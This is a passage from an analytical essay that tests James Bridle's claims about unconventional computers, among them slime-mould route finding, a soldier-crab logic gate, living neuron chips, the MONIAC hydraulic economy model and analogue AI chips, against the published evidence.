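| 4 | 3 | 10 of 12 | 21.6 | 153.3 | 142.0 | 100 |
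| 5 | 12 | 10 of 11 | 24.9 | 150.0 | 129.2 | 112 |
| 6 | 60 | 10 of 12 | 34.9 | 145.2 | 133.3 | 100 |
| 7 | 360 | 10 of 11 | 39.6 | 146.0 | 137.6 | 121 |
| 8 | 2,520 | 21 of 23 | 45.9 | 149.1 | 133.8 | 117 |

The times rise roughly in a straight line, while the number of possible tours grows far faster. But five points, from four to eight cities, are too few to establish that the relationship is linear. A quadratic curve, 13.5 + *n*²/2 minutes for *n* cities, fits nearly as well and is never more than three and a half minutes out. Zhu and colleagues also used the same 64-lane chip for every map, so that signals inside the mould always had the same distance to travel. A hundred cities would need 10,000 lanes, which at 0.45 millimetres each would form a ring about a metre and a half across. Signals would take much longer to cross it.

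"Solve" is also too strong a word, because the mould never found the shortest eight-city tour in 21 successful trials. Its average tour was within about the best fifth of all tours, clearly better than chance, but keeping the shortest of three or four random tours would do about as well. Speed means little unless the tours must also be good, since writing down the cities in any order produces a legal tour in linear time.

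The digital computer in the loop also did a surprising amount of work. Its rule for eight cities used a table of 4,096 weights, many of them zero, and it updated the lights about 460 times in 45.9 minutes, which makes nearly two million entries to go through. By comparison, measuring all 2,520 tours takes about 20,000 additions and is certain to find the shortest.

Zhu and colleagues tried to show that the mould's own rhythms mattered. They added random noise to the computer's measurements, and at the higher noise level the success rate with eight cities fell from 91 per cent to 50 per cent and the tours became barely better than average. This fits their theory that coordinated pulses help the mould search, but the noise went into the computer's measurements, not the mould, and bad measurements could spoil the control of almost anything.

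The simulation by Zhu and colleagues makes a narrower version of Bridle's claim reasonable. In their software model of the mould, the number of steps grew almost linearly as the number of cities rose from ten to twenty. Each step took longer on a larger map, though, because an ordinary processor handles the weights one after another and their number grows as *n*⁴. Zhu and colleagues say that the total time on such a machine isn't linear. A machine that updates every lane at once might keep the time linear, but it would need far more hardware.

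Digital computers, meanwhile, solve enormous maps exactly. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes the record for a road map, which William Cook and colleagues set in March 2025. No reordering of the 81,998 stops would save even one second of the estimated walking time. Keld Helsgaun found the tour the day after he received the data, but proving that nothing shorter exists brought the total to about 44 years of processor time, spread over many processors in three months, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. The team has also solved a map of 119,614 stars, its largest by number of stops, but the University of Waterloo's *hyg119614* notes that this one splits into two problems.

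The proof doesn't require checking the tours one at a time. The program first allows fractions, such as half a salesman on each branch of a fork, which makes the problem easy but the answer too short. It then adds rules that every real tour obeys and solves the problem again, which raises the answer. When this lower limit equals the length of the best tour found, that tour must be the shortest. Bridle is right that the problem is hard in general, because nobody knows a method that is sure to be fast on every map. But the claim about supercomputers is very far from correct. A desktop Mac took 0.88 seconds to find the shortest tour of 383 Korean mountains, according to the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*.

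Saito, Aono and Kasai (2020), in *Amoeba-inspired analog electronic computing system integrating resistance crossbar*, replaced both the mould and the digital computer with an analogue circuit. In their "electronic amoeba", capacitors charge and discharge in place of growing branches, and a grid of resistors applies the penalties to all of them at once. The circuit they built handled only four cities, which allow three tours. It found the shortest tour on four of five maps but not on the fifth, where the best two tours differed by 1 per cent. For ten to thirty cities, they simulated the circuit on a conventional computer, which took six days for a thirty-city map. The simulated circuit reached a legal tour every time, and its estimated search time grew linearly with the number of cities. The researchers predict that a full-sized version would beat a simple digital search method on large maps.

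### The crab gate

The crab computer is based on an imaginary one made of billiard balls. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described a frictionless table on which a ball stands for 1 and an empty path for 0. If two balls arrive together where their paths cross, they knock each other onto new paths. A ball on a new path therefore means that both inputs were 1, which is the logical operation AND. If only one ball arrives, it carries straight on, which shows that its input was 1 and the other was 0. Enough collisions, with fixed mirrors to steer the balls, can perform any calculation that a digital circuit can. But a tiny error in a ball's direction grows with every collision.

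In *Robust Soldier Crab Ball Gate*, Gunji, Nishiyama and Adamatzky (2012) hoped that swarms would hold their course better. They had watched soldier crabs on Iriomote Island in Japan, where small groups seldom enter the water but a large swarm crosses a lagoon without hesitation. The swarm stays together even though the crabs inside it constantly change places. In their simulation, each crab has several possible moves and prefers a spot that other crabs could also reach. Its neighbours follow into the gaps, so some disorder inside the swarm helps to hold it together.

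In the crab gate, a swarm starts at the lower left, the lower right or both. A lone swarm runs along the wall and crosses to the exit on the far side. When two swarms merge, their sideways motions cancel and the combined swarm takes the middle exit, so that exit gives AND. If a swarm always starts on the right, the left exit gives NOT, because crabs come out there only when no swarm starts on the left. The simulated gates gave the correct output every time, as long as no outside noise disturbed the swarms.

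Forty real crabs did less well. The researchers put them in an acrylic corridor with a cork floor, gave them about two minutes to settle, and then raised plates that cast shadows, which the crabs fled as they would a bird's. The researchers raised both plates in every trial, only to make the crabs run. The input was where the crabs started. The liveblog of Bridle's talk wrongly describes the shadows as the inputs.

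Over 21 trials, the AND gate's output was correct at a rate of 0.81 with a swarm on the left alone, 0.76 with one on the right alone and 0.52 with swarms on both sides. If an empty gate counts as always correct, the average over the four possible inputs is about 0.77, compared with 0.75 for a gate that always outputs 0.

The case with two swarms has further problems. The researchers counted the crabs leaving by each side exit and read the answer as 1 if the counts differed by no more than four. Two swarms that ran straight past each other would also have passed this test. Most of the crabs took the middle exit, which is better evidence that the swarms merged. The researchers also used forty crabs for a lone swarm but only twenty on each side when there were two, so they had to know both inputs before deciding how many crabs represented a 1. Nobody could make that adjustment in a circuit,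 where each gate feeds the next. Gunji and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and so far the crab computer consists of one unreliable gate.

In the Hamburg talk, Bridle asked whether people could build a Turing machine with crabs. In principle they could, given reliable gates and some form of memory. But a crab computer would be an odd example in an argument for non-binary machines, because the crab gate computes ordinary binary logic. The computer could calculate exactly what a laptop can, but much more slowly.

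### Living components today

Adamatzky himself said that slime mould computers can take days to solve a problem, fail nearly 30 per cent of the time and have no chance of beating silicon. He expected them to be useful, if at all, in disposable sensors that need to repair themselves but don't need to be fast. He also had hopes for the memristor, a resistor whose resistance depends on how much current has already passed through it, so it can act as memory. The mould's tubes behave this way, and so do some fungi. In October 2025 John LaRocco and colleagues at Ohio State University reported memristors made from shiitake mushrooms that switched up to 5,850 times a second with about 90 per cent accuracy. Ordinary memory chips are hundreds of thousands of times faster.

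Companies have concentrated on nerve cells. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian firm, reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip had improved at the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' activity moved the bat. The cells received a regular signal after a hit and an irregular one after a miss. In 2025 the company began selling the CL1, a box that keeps human neurons alive on a chip and connects them to ordinary software, for about $35,000. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents out remote access to small clumps of human brain cells. These products are research tools, and none competes with a conventional computer on practical work. They also show that a company can own a living computer just as it can own any other.

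The ethical questions depend on the organism. A slime mould has no nervous system, so there is little reason to think that light hurts it. However, Jonathan Birch and colleagues at the London School of Economics found strong evidence in a 2021 review that true crabs, which include soldier crabs, are sentient, and British law has recognised crabs as sentient since 2022. In a short ethical note, Gunji and colleagues reported that they needed no licence, kept the trials brief, saw no injuries and released the crabs afterwards. That seems a reasonable defence of a small experiment, but it would not cover a working computer, because fear drives the gate and every new calculation would require frightening the crabs again.

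Bridle's attitude to these organisms is more respectful than the approach in the experiments they cite. Bridle told NEXT that finding routes is "just a party trick" for slime moulds, and that people might learn far more by working out what else to ask them. The Tokyo map, the salesman's chip and the crab gate all gave the organism a human problem to solve. The earthquake research Bridle recommends requires much less of its goats and sheep, which wear a sensor and otherwise carry on grazing.

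## The MONIAC and other computers that run on water

The MONIAC is an analogue computer that models a country's economy. An analogue computer represents each quantity by a continuous physical one, and the MONIAC uses amounts of coloured water. It has no living parts, and anyone can watch it work. The full-sized version is about seven feet tall.

Bill Phillips (1914–1975), an electrical engineer from New Zealand, came to the London School of Economics (LSE) in 1946 to study sociology. He had spent more than three years in Japanese prison camps, where he built secret radios. According to *The Phillips Machine and 3D Models in Economics* (de Vries, 2024), he attended lectures on interest rates in 1949 and thought they confused stocks of money with flows. The difference between water in a tank and water running through a pipe is clear to an engineer, so Phillips drew the theory as plumbing. His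 friend Walter Newlyn supplied much of the economics and got £100 for materials from Leeds University.

They built the prototype that summer in a garage in Croydon. Bissell (2007) writes in *The Moniac* that the pumps were air force surplus and some small parts came from a friend's dolls'-eye factory. In November Phillips demonstrated it to the LSE's economists. Some had come to laugh, but Wiles (2012) reports in *Fluid Assets* that nobody did. Phillips had barely passed his degree, but within a year the LSE had made him a lecturer.

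### Following the water

A pump lifts the water to the top of the machine, where it represents the national income, and gravity brings it down. Taxes branch off first, and government spending returns lower down. Households save part of what remains and spend the rest. Savings run into a tank that represents the money markets, and investment flows out of it back into the main stream. Some spending leaves the country as imports, while exports bring water back. The water that reaches the bottom tank represents total spending, and because all spending is also somebody's income, the pump returns it to the top.

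A simplified example shows how this amounts to calculation. Suppose 40 per cent of income leaks away as taxes, savings and imports, while government spending, investment and exports put back a fixed 100 units a minute. If income is 200, the leaks take out 80, so the bottom tank fills and income rises. It stops rising when the leaks also reach 100, at an income of 100/0.4 = 250. If the operator then opens a valve to raise the amount put back to 110, income settles at 110/0.4 = 275, so ten extra units of spending have added 25 to income. Economists call this the multiplier. The first 10 units become income, people pass on 6 of them, then 3.6, then 2.16, and the series adds up to 25.

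The bottom tank also determines how fast income gets there. Phillips needed the outflow to be proportional to the water level, but doubling the depth above an ordinary hole raises the flow by only 41 per cent. He therefore cut a slot that narrows towards the top, so that doubling the depth doubles the flow. If the tank holds *T* minutes' worth of income, then income *Y* in the example obeys

*T* × d*Y*/d*t* = 110 − 0.4*Y*.

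If income starts at 250, the solution is *Y* = 275 − 25*e*^(−0.4*t*/*T*). The water level follows the same curve, so nobody has to calculate it. De Vries says that one trip round the machine took about half a minute and represented three or four months. If *T* is the time for one trip, income reaches about 258 after the first trip and 272 after the fifth.

The real machine represented nine such equations. Floats in the tanks pulled cords that moved Perspex plates, and a curved slot in each plate opened or closed a valve. An operator who thought taxes would rise faster with income could put in a plate with a differently curved slot, without needing a formula.

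The machine also clarified an old argument about whether saving always equals investment. Saving runs into a tank and investment runs out, so the two are equal only when the water level is steady. In another popular demonstration, one student controlled taxes and public spending and another controlled monetary policy. Both had the same target for national income, but each had to ignore the other. The results were "invariably disastrous", according to Doron Swade, a Science Museum curator, in the Computer Conservation Society's *Computer Resurrection* (1995).

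### Did governments use it?

Bridle told Vaughan-Lee that the MONIAC modelled the economy "better than any other way that had been developed at the time", and that government departments used versions of it to develop budgets. According to NEXT's report of the Hamburg talk, Bridle said the Treasury had commissioned several and used them to inform policy.

Some museum and university pages support the first claim. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's factsheet *A. W. H. (Bill) Phillips, MBE and The MONIAC* says the machine could perform calculations that no other computer of the time could. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Phillips Machine* adds that digital computers took years to catch up. Swade disagrees, and he has the better evidence. Cambridge's electronic computer EDSAC began work in the same summer that Phillips was working in the Croydon garage, and by the early 1950s Phillips was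 modelling economies on an electronic analogue computer. Economists also had methods that needed no machine. In 1936 Jan Tinbergen presented a model of the Dutch economy with more than twenty equations, fitted to real statistics.

The MONIAC's accuracy is usually given as ±4 per cent, although Engineering New Zealand's *MONIAC and Bill Phillips* gives ±2. Both figures describe how closely the water follows the equations, not how closely the equations match the British economy. The encyclopedia entry *MONIAC Computer* conflates the two when it calls the machine "quite accurate, and thus an effective economic simulator". None of the histories mentions a test comparing the machine's forecasts with those of another method, so the claim that it was "better than any other" is unsupported.

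The budget claim has none either. Science Museum Group's *Phillip's Economic Computer* puts the number built at about fourteen, and Bissell at about a dozen. The histories together name the owners of fourteen, so it is unlikely that the Treasury had several. The LSE had two, and there was one each at Leeds, Cambridge, Liverpool, Birmingham, Manchester, Melbourne, Harvard, Istanbul, Rotterdam and Roosevelt College in Chicago. The Ford Motor Company and the Central Bank of Guatemala bought the other two, at a price of £1,500 according to Wiles. De Vries adds that General Motors and the International Monetary Fund placed orders.

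Nearly all the documented uses of the MONIAC are in teaching. The Central Bank of Guatemala bought a machine and may have used it for other purposes, but the histories record only the purchase. New Zealand's central bank has a working MONIAC in its museum, and Ng and Wright's *Introducing the MONIAC* states that the bank does not use it for policy analysis.

### Concrete, rivers and a bucket

Other water machines in Bridle's chapter did more practical work. In 1936 the Soviet engineer Vladimir Lukyanov built a "water integrator" to calculate how heat moves through concrete, which can crack if it cools unevenly. He treated the concrete as a series of slices and represented each with a vessel of water. The water level stood for the slice's temperature, the vessel's width for the slice's capacity to hold heat, and the narrow tubes between vessels for the concrete's resistance to heat flow. Water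 flowed from vessels with higher levels to those with lower levels, as heat flows from hotter slices to colder ones. A Soviet factory began making the machines in 1955. Bridle writes that Soviet institutions used water computers into the 1980s, in a passage from the book quoted in *Beyond Human Intelligence*, a reader's collection of excerpts.

Wink's *What would it mean to build AI like octopuses, fungi or forests?* also lists the US Army's model of the Mississippi basin among Bridle's examples. The Army Corps of Engineers began building it in 1943, partly with the labour of German prisoners of war, and it covered 200 acres near Jackson, Mississippi. One foot of the model represented 2,000 feet horizontally but only 100 feet vertically, because using the same scale vertically would have made the rivers too shallow to flow properly. This made the slopes twenty times too steep, so the engineers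 roughened the channels until the model reproduced past floods. During the Missouri flood of April 1952, they used the model to predict where the water would rise over the levees. Bridle would have done better to cite this model as the water computer that governments relied on.

The bucket is the oddest of these machines. In "Pattern Recognition in a Bucket" (2003), Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used small motors to make waves in a tank on an overhead projector, and filmed the pattern of light and dark. A digital computer fed the pictures to perceptrons, the simplest artificial neurons. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold. It cannot learn to output 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is on, because each input would have to pass the threshold alone, and the two together would then pass it too. The problem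 becomes easy if the picture includes a spot that lights up only when two waves meet, because subtracting twice that spot's brightness cancels the total when both inputs are on.

With the water's help, the perceptrons could also tell the spoken word "zero" from "one". Bridle fairly describes how the water turns a simple signal into a richer one that is easier to sort. The learning still happened in an ordinary computer, and both tasks had binary answers.

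### What can people see?

Bridle values the MONIAC above all because people can see how it works, and contrasts "understanding how answers are arrived at" with merely hearing the outcome. Phillips had the same aim. He wrote in 1950 that electronic systems might well be more accurate and flexible, but that he wanted "exposition rather than accurate calculation".

Real water seems to matter for this. In the 1980s the Dutch central bank had an animation called FYSIOEN, which displayed a complicated economic model as coloured tanks on a screen. It did little to help people understand the model. De Vries reports that some areas filled up without any tap opening, because the equations behind the picture did not obey the laws of hydraulics. This could not have happened in Phillips's machine, where the water filling a tank had to come from somewhere.

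But a viewer who can see the flow may still miss the economic assumptions. Anyone can watch a valve close as income falls and look at the plate that controls it, but they can't see why the plate has that shape. The MONIAC follows John Maynard Keynes, who held that total spending largely determines national income. A machine based on a worse theory would run just as smoothly. Allan McRobie, the engineer who restored Cambridge's MONIAC, says in Nautilus' *The Rube Goldberg Machine That Mastered Keynesian Economics* that it represents the Keynesian equations very well, but that he can't say whether they are a good model of reality.

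A machine's omissions are even harder to see. Phillips had no good way to represent rising prices, so he drilled a hole in one of the tubes. Whenever there was inflation, water squirted onto the floor and his colleagues mopped it up. Wages and profits run together in one stream, so the machine cannot show who is getting richer. The economist Kate Raworth objects in *Doughnut Economics* (2017) that it ignores the energy an economy needs, even though Phillips had to switch on an electric pump to start it. The water may even hide such gaps, because it obeys the laws of physics and can make a debatable theory look like a physical law.

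The MONIAC is also legible mainly because it is small. If someone built a modern AI model out of pipes, with a valve for each of its billions of weights, nobody could follow it. Stafford Beer couldn't read his pond, and nobody can interpret the ripples in Fernando and Sojakka's tank just by looking at them. A short digital program is easier to check than either. Legibility is a sensible requirement for any machine that helps make public decisions, but it isn't a general reason to prefer analogue ones.

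### What lies between 0 and 1

Bridle also told Vaughan-Lee that the world is analogue, and that when people put everything into ones and zeros, whatever happens in between "is lost". When people then act on this digital model and try to make the world fit it, Bridle calls the result "a deep violence".

Taken literally, the point about loss is wrong. A computer can store one half, or 0.4999, by using more digits, and ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps about sixteen significant digits. If a reading on the MONIAC could be off by 4 per cent of the full scale in either direction, the scale could reliably distinguish only about thirteen levels, which a digital computer can represent with four bits. Lukyanov's machine also had gaps, since it gave one temperature to each slice of concrete and none to the points in between. Money itself comes in whole coins, the smallest of which in Britain in 1949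 was the farthing, but the MONIAC represented it with water, which varies continuously.

Hava Siegelmann showed in 1995 that an analogue network with infinitely precise weights could compute things that no Turing machine can. But every real tank and wire is noisy, and in 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed that ordinary kinds of noise make such a network less powerful than a Turing machine.

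Tiny differences can still matter a lot. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a digital weather simulation from a printout that gave 0.506 where the computer's memory had held 0.506127, and after a while the new weather looked nothing like the old. This is the best case for Bridle's worry about lost detail, but it applies at least as strongly to a water computer, where a ripple or a slow leak would have the same effect.

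Bridle could answer that they are objecting to how people forget that models are models and "take them for the world itself", as they put it in the book. This is a much better argument, though it applies to analogue models too. Phillips himself published one in 1958, a smooth curve relating British unemployment to the growth of wages. Other economists treated it as showing that a government could choose its mix of unemployment and inflation, but in the 1970s both rose together. Historians dispute how far governments had relied on the curve, but anyone who did was trusting an analogue model.

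Bridle may be right that a tank of pink water is harder to mistake for the British economy than a number on a screen is. The claim is worth testing, because the advantage might disappear as soon as someone copies the tank's reading into a report.

### Analogue chips for AI

Bissell's *A great disappearing act* (2004) takes up a historian's description of the analogue computer as one of the "great disappearing acts of the twentieth century". By May 2026, Silicon Chip's *Analog Computers, Part 1* (2026) was describing a comeback. AI is a large part of the reason. Most of the work in running a neural network is multiplying numbers by stored weights and adding up the results, and a digital chip often uses more energy to fetch the weights than to do the arithmetic. An analogue chip can store each weight as the conductance of a tiny resistor. The current through the resistor equals the voltage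 times the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add together.

In September 2025 Kirill Kalinin and colleagues at Microsoft Research described an analogue computer that does its multiplication with light. The signal goes round a loop until it stops changing, much as income settles in the MONIAC. They estimated that a full-sized version could perform 500 trillion operations a second per watt, more than a hundred times as many as a leading graphics chip. The one they built handled at most 4,096 weights. EnCharge AI, an American start-up, announced a laptop chip in May 2025 and said it could perform 200 trillion operations a second on about 8 watts.

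Precision is still a problem, but engineers are finding ways to improve it. In October 2025 Zhong Sun and colleagues at Peking University reported that they had solved small sets of equations to 24-bit precision on analogue chips whose cells each held only three bits. One circuit computed a rough solution, another measured the remaining error, and the system repeated the process until the error was tiny.

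These machines meet Bridle's demand for computers that do more than shuffle ones and zeros, but they don't change who owns the computer or what it is for. In December 2025 the start-up Unconventional AI raised $475 million to build energy-saving AI hardware that computes with the physics of its circuits. A company can use such hardware to run the same model for the same profit, and may use any energy it saves to run the model more.

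Laptop chips could help a little with decentralisation, because people could run a model at home without sending their data to a company. They would still depend on whoever trained the model, and nobody can watch the currents in a sealed chip as students once watched water move through Phillips's MONIAC.
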